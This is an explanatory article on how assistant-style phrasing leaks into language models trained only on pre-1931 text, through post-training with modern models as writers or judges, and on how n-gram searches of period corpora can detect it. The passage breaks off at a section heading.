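# Detecting Modern Chatbot Phrasing in Language Models Trained on Historical Text

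## What is a chatbot-register anachronism?

A chatbot-register anachronism is wording, tone or layout typical of present-day AI assistants that appears in the answers of a language model trained on old text. Several research groups and hobbyists have trained such models on books and newspapers from before a chosen year, such as 1913 or 1931, and then trained them to hold a conversation. After this conversational training, a model's answer may contain no facts from after the chosen year and still read like a modern assistant's.

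Take a household question of about 1910: how does one cure a damp cellar? Neither of the following answers is genuine. Both are inventions, written to differ only in manner. The first imitates a domestic manual of the time:

> A damp cellar is commonly owing to want of air. Open the windows on dry days and keep them shut in wet weather; lime-wash the walls each spring; and set a box of quicklime in the worst corner, renewing it as often as it slakes. Should the damp persist, the drains are at fault, and a builder must be sent for.

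The second, also invented, is in assistant style:

> I'd be happy to help! A damp cellar is usually the result of poor ventilation. Here are some key steps you can take:
>
> - Open the windows on dry days and close them in wet weather.
> - Lime-wash the walls every spring.
> - Place a box of quicklime in the dampest corner and replace it once it has slaked.
>
> It's important to note that every cellar is different. If the damp persists, consider consulting a builder about the drains. Let me know if you would like more detail!

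Both versions give the same advice, including the quicklime, and no statement in the second would have been false in 1910. But the second version opens by offering help to someone who has already asked for it, splits one sentence of instructions into bullet points, warns that cellars differ, and ends by inviting another question. Among the smaller changes, the manual tells the reader to send for a builder, while the assistant suggests considering it.

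Linguists use the word "register" for the way of writing that suits a situation, such as a sermon or a telegram. The chatbot register is narrower than modern English, since a newspaper report from 2026 is modern but has none of a chatbot's habits. "Register anachronism" is the wider term, for any wording, tone or layout that does not fit the period, whether or not a fact is out of date. It includes wording that is too old for the period. In *Chronologic*, a benchmark of how well models represent the years 1831 to 1930, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found that recent commercial models put "thees and thous" into nineteenth-century dialogue where they do not belong.

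### Models built from old text

A historical language model is one pretrained only on text from before a stated cutoff year. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) call such models "vintage" in *Introducing talkie* and credit the word to the AI researcher Owain Evans. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth prefer the name in their title, *History LLMs* (large language models).

The cutoff has to hold from the start of training. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a paper on a model of Classical Chinese, sets MonadGPT apart because its maker took a modern model and trained it further on old text, so it has no real cutoff. A present-day assistant told to play Abraham Lincoln doesn't meet this requirement either. In Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, the historian Benjamin Breen writes that "underneath the top hat" it is still a 2026 chatbot.

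Breen's remark has some experimental support. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o passages from books of 1905 to 1914 and told it to continue them in the same style. They then used a second model, trained to date prose, to estimate when each continuation was written. The estimates for GPT-4o peaked in the twenty-first century. Their distance from the estimates for genuine passages was 0.310, where 0 means the two distributions are identical. Showing GPT-4o twenty examples instead of one did not help (0.350). The distance was only 0.006 for GPT-1914, a small model pretrained only on books from 1880 to 1914. Fine-tuning a modern model on period passages reduced the distance to 0.002, but in a separate test expert readers could still tell its answers from genuine text more often than not.

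Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across billions of tokens of running text. The resulting base model only continues text, as *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on models of pre-1918 Polish, notes of its own base model. Given a question, it may well produce another question, as if continuing a page of them. Post-training is all the later training that teaches the model to follow instructions and converse. It usually includes supervised fine-tuning, which uses example pairs of instruction and answer, and often preference optimisation, which uses judgments of which of two answers is better. In historical models the judge has often been a modern language model, which is one way modern habits can enter these models.

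A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during its development. Researchers can compare checkpoints to look for the stage at which a phrase first appeared. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, talkie-lm offers base and instruction-tuned checkpoints of Talkie, the model that Levine and colleagues built, and a comparison model of identical design trained on modern web text. GPT-1900 has more training stages. The model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* lists a base model, then more pretraining on old physics texts, supervised fine-tuning, and finally reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

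The table lists the main English-language models and Ranke-4B, the family from Göttlich's group in Zurich. Parameters are a model's adjustable numbers, and their number gives a rough idea of its size. Most of the figures come from *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026), which introduced TypewriterLM. The details of Mr. Chatterbox's books come from *Mr. Chatterbox is a (weak) Victorian-era ethically trained model* (Willison, 2026).

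| Model | Parameters | Cutoff | Pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930 | 13 billion | end of 1930 | 260 billion tokens of English |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 54 billion tokens of English, from 1700 on |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | several, 1913 to 1946 | 80 billion tokens |
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 1900 | English books and newspapers |
| TimeCapsuleLLM (v2) | 1.22 billion | 1875 | London texts, from 1800 on |
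| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.34 billion | 1899 | 28,035 British books, from 1837 on |

The cutoff limits the date of the training text, but a model need not write as if it were the cutoff year. When Breen asked 100 instances of Talkie what year it was, the median answer was around 1860. A phrase from 1860 is therefore acceptable in Talkie's answers, and a phrase counts against the model only if it is foreign to the whole period up to its 1930 cutoff.

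### Register anachronism and factual leakage

Factual leakage is a model's knowledge of events after its cutoff year. In an example from Levine and colleagues, Talkie was asked who was president of the United States in 1936, and it named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed New Deal laws. It answered in two plain sentences, with no greeting, bullet point or disclaimer. The same report describes the opposite case, an earlier version of Talkie with 7 billion parameters that came out of reinforcement learning "speaking in listicles", or answering in lists. Such a list may contain no fact later than 1930, so chatbot phrasing and factual leakage can occur separately.

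Factual and register anachronisms also tend to have different origins. Anachronistic facts mostly come from the pretraining text, while the listicles came from post-training. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's factual slips, on the founding of Czecho-Slovakia in 1918 and on the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals and other serials. These were catalogued under the year the series began, so later volumes passed the date filter.

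Tests of a model's cutoff usually use events. Luo and colleagues assembled 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and measured how surprising each description was to a model in bits per byte, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gives the text, divided by the text's length in bytes. Surprise rose around the cutoff in the historical models and stayed flat in a modern one. They also asked the models directly about 1,744 of the events. The conversational version of Talkie gave a correct account of 53.3% of those before its cutoff and 0.9% of the 1,025 after it, by the looser of two marking schemes. By that standard, Talkie leaks few facts from after its cutoff. The judge marked the answers for knowledge of the event, so the test doesn't show whether they sound like an assistant.

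Some sentences have both faults. When Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens asked models to answer as a writer of 1914, up to 20% of answers, depending on the model, included disclaimers such as "I am not familiar with *x* as of 1914". Such a sentence mentions something the writer should not have heard of, and it sounds like a chatbot explaining its limits.

### Four kinds of register anachronism

People looked for modern phrasing in period writing well before chatbots. In 2012 Benjamin Schmidt, then at Harvard, compared the scripts of the television drama *Downton Abbey* with Google's counts of n-grams in dated books. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, so "damp cellar" is a 2-gram. In Sapping Attention's *Downton Abbey Anachronisms, Season Finale edition* (2012), Schmidt checked whether each two-word phrase in an episode was more common today than in the period. StatsChat's *Big data and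 Downton Abbey* (2012) reports that some phrases did not appear in print until much later, while others appeared in the period but much more rarely than now.

Schmidt's definition, quoted in the blog post *PROCHRONISMS*, counts a word as an anachronism if its use at the time is "extraordinarily unlikely", even if not impossible. Applied to chatbot answers, the definition covers four kinds of case.

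The simplest chatbot-register anachronism is a word that did not yet exist at the model's training cutoff. Assistants often use "holistic", which derives from "holism", a word Jan Smuts coined in 1926. It would be an anachronism in an answer from TypewriterLM, whose cutoff is 1913, but could be genuine in one from Talkie, whose cutoff is later.

An anachronism can also be a new combination of old words. In *Chronologic*, Underwood and colleagues compare two sentences on blood circulation. An 1888 medical textbook has "The real cause of the flow is the ventricular stroke." A modern model wrote, "The primary driver of blood flow is the heart's contraction and relaxation." Every word in the second sentence existed in 1888, but "primary driver" is rare before 1960. Schmidt's *Hunting for anachronisms in Mad Men and Downton Abbey* gives a similar example from *Mad Men*, a television series set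 in the 1960s, in which a character gets "a callback for" an audition. Schmidt reports that "callback" is about 100 times more common by the 1990s and that the Oxford English Dictionary has no theatrical example before the 1970s.

Another kind of anachronism is a phrase that writers of the period used, but far less often than the model does. Suppose writers of 1910 used "It is important to note" once in several hundred pages. The phrase would be unremarkable in a single answer about cellars, but if it appeared in every third answer, it would be a sign of the chatbot register. Identifying this kind therefore requires counting phrases across a set of answers. It can also be hard to distinguish from new combinations, because a phrase that seems new may just have been too rare to appear in the books searched.

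The last kind is a phrase that existed at the time but appears where writers of the period would not have used it. A letter-writer or a fictional character in 1900 could offer to be of help, but an encyclopedia entry did not begin with such an offer. Layout can be anachronistic in the same way. Cookery books printed lists, but a numbered list would have been an odd reply to a question about the soul.

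The sentence "I'd be happy to help" shows why these distinctions are needed. A dictionary of first uses would not flag it, because every word in it is centuries old. Its 2-grams, "I'd be", "be happy", "happy to" and "to help", were all ordinary English in 1850. A search for the whole sentence might find a few examples in dialogue or letters from the period, which would seem to show that it isn't an anachronism. Where the sentence appears and how often it is used are modern, but dates of first use don't record either.

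Judging whether a phrase is anachronistic requires a period reference corpus, a dated collection of genuine texts from the period to compare against. The *Pre-1900 Corpus*, which supplied GPT-1900's training text, illustrates the format, with each document's year of publication, title and source. A contrast corpus is a collection of modern text, either general or written by AI assistants, that shows what the unwanted phrasing looks like.

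A detector of chatbot phrasing will make mistakes. Its false positive rate is the share of genuine period passages that it wrongly flags. The authentic baseline is the score or flag rate it gives to genuine period prose that its makers did not use to build it. The leakage rate is the share of a model's answers that show the chatbot register, estimated by correcting the detector's raw count for its errors.

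### Why the wording matters

Historians and social scientists want to use these models as evidence. Göttlich and colleagues hope the models will extend measurements of attitudes and beliefs back in time, to people whom no survey can reach. In such work, a change in phrasing can change the meaning. Underwood and colleagues point out that "real cause" implies a single cause, while "primary driver" does not. A historian who mistook the modern phrase for the language of 1888 would attribute to Victorian physicians a caution about causes that came from the model.

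Careful reading is a weak safeguard against anachronisms. In WNYC Studios' *Lexicon Valley takes on Mad Men*, Bob Garfield observes that viewers miss verbal anachronisms because modern speech sounds to them like how people talk. In the 2025 study by Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, three expert readers all found it hard to judge whether answers were plausible for a writer in 1914, though they were judging facts and attitudes as well as style. They agreed 79.4% of the time, but much of that agreement could have come by chance because most answers passed. Their agreement corrected for chance was 0.554, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

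Modern phrasing may also be a sign that a model was trained on modern text. Luo and colleagues argue that removing factual references from training examples written by a modern model is not enough, because leakage persists "at the level of language distribution itself". The demonstration page for Mr. Chatterbox, *Mr. Chatterbox (Beta)*, describes the model as "not a modern AI putting on an accent". Yet the example conversations used to fine-tune it came from Claude Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, and Willison thinks this dilutes the claim that nothing from after 1899 went into it. A user who cannot inspect those conversations can still look for their wording in the model's answers, but it is harder to tell how much, if anything, such wording reveals about the model's values.

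## How does chatbot phrasing get into a model that has read only old text?

Chatbot phrasing gets into a historical language model mainly through post-training, because developers build that stage largely from present-day material. Period books contain some questions and answers, in catechisms, plays and letter-writing manuals, but not the thousands of varied requests and direct replies that conversational training needs, so developers have to create them. In most of the projects below, a modern language model wrote questions, wrote answers, chose between answers, or took one side of a conversation. Misdated volumes in the pretraining text can also add modern prose, but that prose rarely includes a chatbot's typical offers of help.

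| Model | Source of the questions | Source of the answers | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930 | period reference works, then synthetic prompts | period reference works, then Talkie itself, partly in chats with Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge |
| Mr. Chatterbox | Claude Haiku and GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku and GPT-4o-mini | not specified |
| GPT-1900 | not specified | a modern model | in one version, a filter against opinions |
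| Ranke-4B | not specified | texts from before the cutoff, by its makers' account | not specified |
| TypewriterLM (small set) | Claude Opus, with human review | passages from before 1913 | a language model as judge |
| TypewriterLM (large set) | TypewriterLM, after training on the small set | passages from before 1913 | a language model as judge |

### Ready-made instruction data

The easiest way to make a base model converse is to fine-tune it on an existing collection of instructions and answers, like those developers use for ordinary assistants. Levine and colleagues decided against this for Talkie because they expected such data to "bake in" modern knowledge, style and expectations of what an assistant should be like.

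The reason lies in how supervised fine-tuning works. The model sees an instruction x and an answer y, and training adjusts its parameters to reduce

loss = −Σ log p(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1)),

where y_t is the answer's t-th token. The sum gives every token the same weight, so "I'd be happy to help" counts for as much, token for token, as the advice about quicklime. The advice changes from one example to the next while the opening recurs, and a model picks up whatever recurs most easily.

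Supervised fine-tuning has a limited effect, however, because it trains the model to imitate example answers. If a tenth of those answers open with an offer of help, a model that fits them well will open about a tenth of its answers to similar questions that way.

A developer can avoid some of these problems by using only instruction data from before the cutoff. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) describes conversational models that follow this rule throughout training. They are meant to prevent lookahead bias, which arises when a model seems to forecast an event that it has read about. A date rule suits that purpose, since a bulleted forecast reveals no more about the future than one in prose. But the rule is little use for a model whose training text stops at 1913, because nobody had compiled instruction data by then. Hiring people to write some now would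 not help either. Luo and colleagues rule out both human annotators and leading modern models because they would bring in information and perspectives that the cutoff is meant to exclude.

### Answers written by a modern model

Mr. Chatterbox shows why developers use modern models even when they would rather not. According to Willison, Trip Venturella, who made Mr. Chatterbox, first tried to train it on plays by Oscar Wilde and George Bernard Shaw, but they did not yield enough pairs of remark and reply. Venturella then extracted dialogue from the Victorian books, with poor results. Only synthetic conversations from Claude Haiku and GPT-4o-mini worked.

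The resulting model does not sound much like an assistant. In Willison's example, a user asks how to behave at dinner, and the model's reply begins "My good fellow, one might presume" and gives no advice about dinner. The reply may reflect a modern model's idea of a Victorian gentleman, passed on through the synthetic conversations, but it may equally come from the novels or from the limits of a very small model. Willison compares talking to it with using a Markov chain, a much simpler kind of text generator. If the conversations are the source, the phrasing is still a register anachronism, but a search for offers of help and bullet points would miss it.

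GPT-1900 also learned to converse from a modern model. Luo and colleagues describe its fine-tuning answers as freely generated, meaning that no rule tied their wording to period texts. The model card *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)* describes the version used as the starting point for the project's physics models. It was trained on 32,489 conversation pairs, from which the developers had removed strong opinions, political positions and moral judgments that did not suit the period. This filter applied to what the answers asserted, so an answer about magnetism that opened by praising the question and closed by offering to say more could pass. The filter may even have made the style more like an assistant's, since writers of 1900 were often freer with their opinions than chatbots are.

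Fine-tuning that version took only 44 steps, or updates of the model's parameters. A short run can be enough to teach a model a way of answering, because the base model already has the vocabulary and grammar and only needs to learn which style to use. The number of steps is therefore a poor guide to how much modern influence a model has received.

Göttlich and colleagues write that they "pretrain and fine-tune language models exclusively on texts available prior to" the cutoff, which would exclude this route for Ranke-4B. On its face, this is the strictest policy in the table. But it covers only the source texts, and old texts rarely come as a request followed by a reply. Someone, or some program, has to choose the passages, cut them to length and supply the questions, and the group's account does not cover how this was done. The group promised to document the full training pipeline later.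 Without those details, the policy is a reason to expect less chatbot phrasing from Ranke-4B, but not enough to rule it out.

### A modern model as judge

Talkie is the most informative case, because its makers started from period material and described what they did next. They first made instruction-answer pairs from old books with a regular structure: etiquette manuals, letter-writing manuals, cookbooks, dictionaries, encyclopedias, and collections of poems and fables. Their examples include *Beadle's Dime Book of Practical Etiquette* (1859) and *Henley's Twentieth Century Formulas* (1914). The regular structure makes the conversion simple. In a cookbook, for example, the name of a dish can become the request and the method that follows can become the answer. Levine and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on these pairs in a simple chat format.

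The released 13-billion-parameter model still writes in the style of those books. Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* (2026) reproduces an answer about paying calls that could pass for a page of an etiquette manual, including the spelling. In it, a gentleman leaves one of his own cards and "should not call oftner than once a fortnight, in the winter".

A model does not learn from reference works how to summarise a document or keep up a conversation over several turns. Levine and colleagues therefore generated synthetic prompts covering such tasks and had Talkie answer them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the answers, and the team trained Talkie on those judgments by online direct preference optimisation, which makes the answer the judge preferred more probable and the one it rejected less so. "Online" means that the model being trained writes the answers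 that are compared, so the answers change as the model does.

During this stage, the judge's average rating of how well Talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 on a five-point scale. The team tested Talkie on prompts kept out of training, so the rise does not come from memorised prompts. But the same judge's preferences had shaped the answers, so part of the gain could come from answers that better match Claude's preferences. The rating does not include a separate measure of period style, which would show how large that part is.

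Levine and colleagues concede that reinforcement learning with AI feedback "inevitably shapes talkie's behavior anachronistically". As evidence, they report that the 7-billion-parameter version answered in listicles after this training. The habit was conspicuous enough for them to notice, but they give no count of the lists before and after, so its frequency is unclear.

A model can learn a format from a judge that only chooses between the model's own answers. No example needs to contain the format, because a language model gives some probability, however small, to almost any sequence of tokens. Suppose that 1% of a model's answers to general questions are lists. If it writes two answers to each of 1,000 questions, about 20 of the pairs will contain one list and one answer in prose. Only the judge's choices in those pairs bear directly on the format. If the judge picks the list in 12 of the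 20, lists become slightly more common in the next round, which gives the judge more mixed pairs in which to reward them. This repeats until most answers are lists.

The mathematics of preference optimisation shows how far this can go. Let p be the share of mixed pairs in which the judge chooses the list, and let β be the setting that controls how closely the model must stay to a reference copy of itself (a smaller β allows more change). If nothing else about the answers affects the choice, and training continues until it reaches its optimum against a fixed reference copy, then

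odds of a list after training = odds before × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β).

*talkie-web-13b-it-dpo (partial checkpoint)* is a rerun of the judging stage on Talkie's twin, which was trained on modern web text. It used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge and a β of 0.05, which makes the exponent 20. With that exponent, a judge that chose the list in only 55% of mixed pairs would raise lists from 1% of answers to about 36%, and a judge that chose it in 60% would raise them to 97%.

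These percentages are illustrations, not estimates for Talkie. Levine and colleagues do not report their β or how often Claude chose a list, and real runs can stop well short of the optimum. The rerun's checkpoint, for example, comes from step 1,500 of a planned 4,000. That run also let the reference copy follow the model as it changed, which would loosen the restraint further. Still, the formula shows that preference optimisation can turn a slight preference into a habit that dominates the answers, whereas imitation tends to reproduce a habit at about the rate it appears in the examples.

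A judge that rates only instruction-following could still score lists higher, because a list may look more complete or make it easier to check that an answer covers every part of a request. It could score answers higher for restating the question or ending with a caution for the same reasons.

The first round of fine-tuning may also have contributed to the listicles. Cookbooks and books of formulas are full of lists, so training on them may have made lists more likely before Claude judged anything. If so, Claude's judgments spread a format that was already there from recipes to other kinds of question. Comparing the 7-billion-parameter model before and after the preference stage, on questions unrelated to cookery or formulas, would show how much each stage contributed.

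The listicles do not seem to be typical of the released model. When Willison asked it for a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle in SVG, a modern image format, it replied in continuous prose that someone had generated such a thing in 1860. Too few answers have been published to show that the lists are gone, and Levine and colleagues do not explain the change. Still, the change suggests that a modern judge makes chatbot phrasing likely, though no particular habit is unavoidable.

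### Synthetic chats with a modern model

Talkie's last training stage was another round of supervised fine-tuning, on synthetic multi-turn conversations between Claude Opus 4.6 and Talkie. The team used rejection sampling, which means generating many conversations and keeping only those that meet some standard. They wanted to "smooth out persistent rough edges" in the model's conversation.

Modern phrasing could enter here in more than one way. If the training covers both sides of a conversation, the model learns to reproduce Claude's sentences directly. Developers usually train only on the replies, in which case Talkie would learn from its own words. But Talkie wrote those words in response to Claude's polite modern English, and language models tend to match the style of the text in front of them. The selection of smooth chats also has an influence, because whoever or whatever judges them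 in 2026 is likely to apply a modern standard of good conversation.

Published descriptions of the conversational model make this stage easy to overlook. Levine and colleagues say the model was made "without relying on modern chat transcripts or instruction-tuning data", which is true only if chats made for the purpose with Claude don't count as modern transcripts. The short description in talkie-lm's Hugging Face listing, *talkie 13b*, includes the reference works and the judge but not the conversations with Claude Opus. A researcher using that listing to decide where to look for modern phrasing would miss one of the likelier sources.

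Levine and colleagues hope eventually to replace Claude with their own historical base models as judges. This would remove the influence of a modern judge's taste, but a base model only continues text, so they would need a way to get preferences from it. A historical judge would also have its own biases. For example, if it favoured text resembling the most common prose in its corpus, it might push every answer towards the style of a newspaper column.

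### TypewriterLM's restriction on words

Luo and colleagues, by contrast, designed TypewriterLM's conversational training to involve modern models as little as possible in producing the answers. They argue that asking a modern model to imitate old prose is not enough, which is consistent with GPT-4o's poor performance at that task.

Their rule allows an answer into the training data only if every word in it appears either in a given passage from a pre-1913 document or on a short list of function words. These are the grammatical words that hold a sentence together, such as "the", "this", "thou", pronouns, conjunctions and auxiliary verbs. Any numeral in the answer must also appear in the passage.

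After the answer is written, a program called a verifier applies the rule. It compares the answer with the passage word by word and rejects the whole answer if a single word fails. Requiring exact matches would reject many sound answers, because scanned books are full of errors from optical character recognition (OCR), the software that turns page images into text. The verifier can therefore rejoin a word divided by a hyphen or a page break, separate two words that OCR ran together, and accept a limited range of grammatical endings. Each repaired word must still be derivable from the passage.

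For the invented manual entry on damp cellars, "Open the windows on dry days" passes the rule because the entry contains all of those words. "Poor ventilation" fails on both words because the entry uses "want of air" instead, even though "ventilation" was common in 1910. "I'd be happy to help" fails because the entry has neither "happy" nor "help". "If the damp persists" should pass, because "persists" differs from the entry's "persist" only in its ending. The rule is much stricter than a ban on words that did not exist in 1913, and it needs no dictionary of first uses.

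The verifier's rule about words and numerals does not control how the words are combined. If a passage on some other subject contained "important" and "note", the phrase "It is important to note that" could pass, because its remaining words are all function words. The rule also does not stop someone from breaking the manual's advice into bullet points. Answers that stay close to old prose will probably contain few such phrases or lists, but that protection comes from their closeness to the source, which the verifier checks only in part.

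Luo and colleagues used the rule to make two training sets. For the small one, they had a language model rank candidate answers by quality and by whether they made sense on their own, and kept the best 1,000. Claude Opus then wrote an instruction for each answer, and human annotators reviewed the instructions for historical coherence and leaked knowledge. The team kept the set small so that people could check it and training would not change the model's original language much. A variant adds 30 multi-turn conversations. Half come from catechisms and from literary exchanges by writers such as Lucian and Dickens. The other half come from British parliamentary debates of 1853 to 1864, with the replies taken word for word from the speeches.

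The large set has 287,860 pairs. To make it, the team reversed the 1,000 pairs and used them to fine-tune the TypewriterLM base model to write a question when given an answer. They ran the fine-tuned model on a large collection of answers that obeyed the rule, then used a language model to filter out incoherent pairs. Only the questions are new, and the answers still come from historical sources, whereas synthetic data usually has both halves written by a model.

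Modern models therefore still influenced TypewriterLM's training. Claude Opus wrote the instructions in the small set, which in turn influenced the question-writer that produced the large one. Modern instructions matter less than modern answers would, because the conversational model learns to produce only the answers. The selection of answers is a more direct route for modern influence. If the ranking model favoured passages that explain things in tidy, self-contained paragraphs, TypewriterLM would learn a somewhat assistant-like preference, even though every sentence was authentic. The verifier could not detect this bias, because it checks each answer separately and the bias would lie in the choice among them.

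### What the restriction costs

To test whether the rule had made TypewriterLM less useful, Luo and colleagues compared it with GPT-1900, whose training answers had no such restriction. They used AlpacaEval, a standard test in which a judge compares two models' answers, but kept only the 376 of its 805 prompts that a model trained on historical text could plausibly answer. GPT-4o-mini judged each pair of answers in both orders, to reduce any bias towards the one shown first. TypewriterLM won 46.5% of the comparisons when trained on the small set and 42.0% when trained on the large set.

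With 376 prompts, chance alone could shift such a percentage by about five points either way. The small-set version may therefore be as good as GPT-1900 by this measure, while the large-set version appears to be somewhat worse. But it is hard to tell from these percentages how much the rule worsens the answers. TypewriterLM has more than twice as many parameters as GPT-1900 and might have been expected to do better, which suggests that the rule does more harm than the percentages show. On the other hand, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, is a modern model. If it favors answers that sound like an assistant's, it would have rated TypewriterLM lower for avoiding that style, as the rule intends.

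A second test, IFEval, depends less on a judge's taste. It has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum length, and Luo and colleagues kept the 263 they considered suitable for historical models. Neither version of TypewriterLM differed significantly from GPT-1900 on any of the four scores. Compared with the conversational version of Talkie, whose training used Claude as a judge, the large-set version was significantly worse on one score and the small-set version on all four. None of the models performed well. On the strict count of individual instructions, Talkie followed 22.6% and GPT-1900 followed 15.4%. Talkie is also nearly twice the size of TypewriterLM and was pretrained on a much larger corpus, so the comparison cannot show how much of its advantage came from its modern judge.

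## When does a phrase's absence from a period corpus show that it is modern?

A phrase's absence from a period corpus is good evidence that the phrase is modern only if it would probably have appeared there if writers of the time had used it as often as the model does. A fairly small corpus can meet this condition, but even one with billions of words can fail it if it contains the wrong kind of writing.

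### The simplest test

The simplest test looks up every short run of words in a model's answer and flags those that the corpus lacks.

1. Normalise the answer and the corpus in the same way. Put everything in lower case, use one form of apostrophe, rejoin words split at line ends, and settle on one spelling for pairs such as "to-day" and "today".
2. Cut the answer into n-grams, usually of two to five words, without running across punctuation.
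3. Count each n-gram in the part of the corpus dated before the model's cutoff.
4. Flag every n-gram with a count of zero.

Small choices in the first step can make an ordinary word look modern. Schmidt (2013), in *Anachronism patterns suggest there's nothing special about words*, had to exclude "anyone" from a check of *Downton Abbey* because older books printed "any one". Schmidt could match about 3,200 distinct 2-grams and 2,800 distinct 3-grams per episode in Google's tables of counts. Other phrases, such as "Earl of Grantham", were missing because the tables leave out phrases that occur in too few books, so a missing phrase may still have appeared in print.

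### Most long phrases are new

Treating every phrase absent from a period corpus as modern would flag far too many phrases, because writers constantly produce new sequences of words. McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021), in *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, compared human-written Wikipedia text with 103 million words of other Wikipedia articles and found that 6% of its 2-grams and 31% of its 3-grams did not occur in the larger collection. At those rates, a genuine passage of 150 words would contain about nine unseen 2-grams and 46 unseen 3-grams.

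A long n-gram from almost any new text will be absent from almost any corpus, even a very large one. In *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024) searched the Pile, a 334-billion-token corpus, for sequences from Reddit posts and scientific papers written after it was compiled. About 5% of the 2-grams and 98% of the 10-grams were missing. These n-grams are runs of tokens, not whole words, so the figures are not exactly comparable with those of McCoy and colleagues.

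Comparing the share of unseen n-grams in the model's answers with the share in genuine prose is not enough to detect modern phrasing. McCoy and colleagues found that models trained on Wikipedia articles produced fewer new 2-grams than people did, 2% to 3% against 6%, so a historical model could pick up several chatbot habits and still look less novel than a real Edwardian writer. The share also depends on temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters into the model's choice of each token. When Merrill and colleagues lowered one model's temperature to 0.5, the share of unseen 10-grams fell from 93% to 71%.

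The genuine period passages also need to be checked for overlap with the reference corpus. Merrill and colleagues found that a quarter of the documents they sampled from the Pile's validation set, which should have been new text, shared a run of 50 tokens with the training set. Popular old books were reprinted many times, so a passage that a researcher has held out may still be in the reference corpus in another edition. Its share of unseen n-grams would then be misleadingly low.

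The absence test becomes much more useful if it flags only n-grams that are missing from the corpus and also recur in answers to unrelated questions. A genuine period passage about cellars may contain 5-grams that are missing from the corpus, but few of them will turn up again in a passage about magnetism, while a stock phrase can appear in answers on both subjects.

### Searching billions of words

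Until recently, long phrases were hard to look up in a large corpus because the usual method stored a count for every n-gram. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) reports that a table of all 5-grams in 1.4 trillion tokens would take 28 terabytes, and it would not include counts for longer phrases.

Their search engine, infini-gram, instead uses a suffix array, which is a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All the places where "feel free to" begins are therefore next to each other in the list. The program finds the first and last by repeatedly halving the list, and the distance between them gives the count. For a corpus of 54 billion tokens, each search takes about 36 halvings. The engine returns a result in under 20 milliseconds on average, whatever the length of the phrase, and can also retrieve the documents that contain it.

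Liu and colleagues' online indexes cover modern collections, so they can serve as contrast corpora but not as period corpora. The team also released software for building an index from one's own text. At seven bytes per token, an index of 54 billion tokens would take about 380 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. The search finds only exact matches, so the text has to be normalised before it is indexed.

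Rusty-DAWG, a tool built by Merrill and colleagues, goes through a whole answer and reports, at each token, the length of the longest run of tokens ending there that also occurs in the corpus. An analyst can then see where the wording stops matching the corpus without choosing an n-gram length in advance. However, the index is about four times as large.

### What zero hits can show

Suppose a phrase has a probability p of starting at any place in a corpus with N places. If the places are independent, the chance of finding no instance is (1 − p)^N. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. If a search finds no instances, we can therefore be 95% confident that the phrase's true rate is below about 3/N. This is the "rule of three", which *Missing data as data* (2022) recommends for judging how far absence of evidence can count as evidence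 of absence.

TypewriterCorpus, a collection of text from 1700 to 1913 that Luo and colleagues assembled for TypewriterLM, illustrates the rule. Nearly all of it comes from the Institutional Data Initiative's *Institutional Books 1.0*, a dataset of 983,004 volumes from Harvard Library, which the team filtered by date and scan quality. Smaller sources include British parliamentary debates and trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court.

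A model that uses a stock phrase once in every hundred 150-word answers uses it once in 15,000 words, or about 67 times per million. The last column shows how many hits each part of the corpus would contain if its writers had used the phrase that often.

| Part of TypewriterCorpus | Million tokens | Upper bound after zero hits, per million | Hits expected at 67 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard library books | 52,736 | 0.00006 | 3.5 million |
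| Parliamentary debates | 193 | 0.02 | 13,000 |
| Old Bailey trials | 39 | 0.08 | 2,600 |
| Literary texts | 31 | 0.1 | 2,100 |
| Dialogues | 0.67 | 4.5 | 45 |
| Pamphlets | 0.08 | 37.5 | 5 |

These figures treat tokens as words. A word takes somewhat more than one token on average, so the true bounds are a little higher. At 1.25 tokens per word, the Old Bailey bound would be 0.10 instead of 0.08. Even so, every bound in the table is below 67 per million, so by this estimate a phrase missing from any one part of the corpus, even the pamphlets, was rarer in that kind of writing than in the model's answers. It may still have existed, because a bound above zero allows a few uses.

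The 95% applies to one phrase and one corpus that the analyst chose beforehand. Someone who looks up 100 phrases should expect a few of the bounds to be wrong. A reader commenting on Cook (2010), *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet*, asks whether someone who finds an error on the first page of a book and none on the next 300 may treat those 300 pages as a separate sample. They may not, at least if they chose those pages because they had no errors. An analyst who finds "happy to help" in the novels but not in the trials, and reports only the trials, makes the same mistake.

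The upper bound should not be treated as an estimate of how often people used the phrase. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that such cautious bounds can backfire in later calculations, and they recommend including whatever else one knows. If an analyst took 4.5 per million as the period rate, the model would seem to overuse the phrase 15-fold, when the real factor might be in the thousands. An analyst who has seen the phrase in letters from 1905 should still count that evidence, even if a small corpus of dialogue has no example.

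### Repetition within texts

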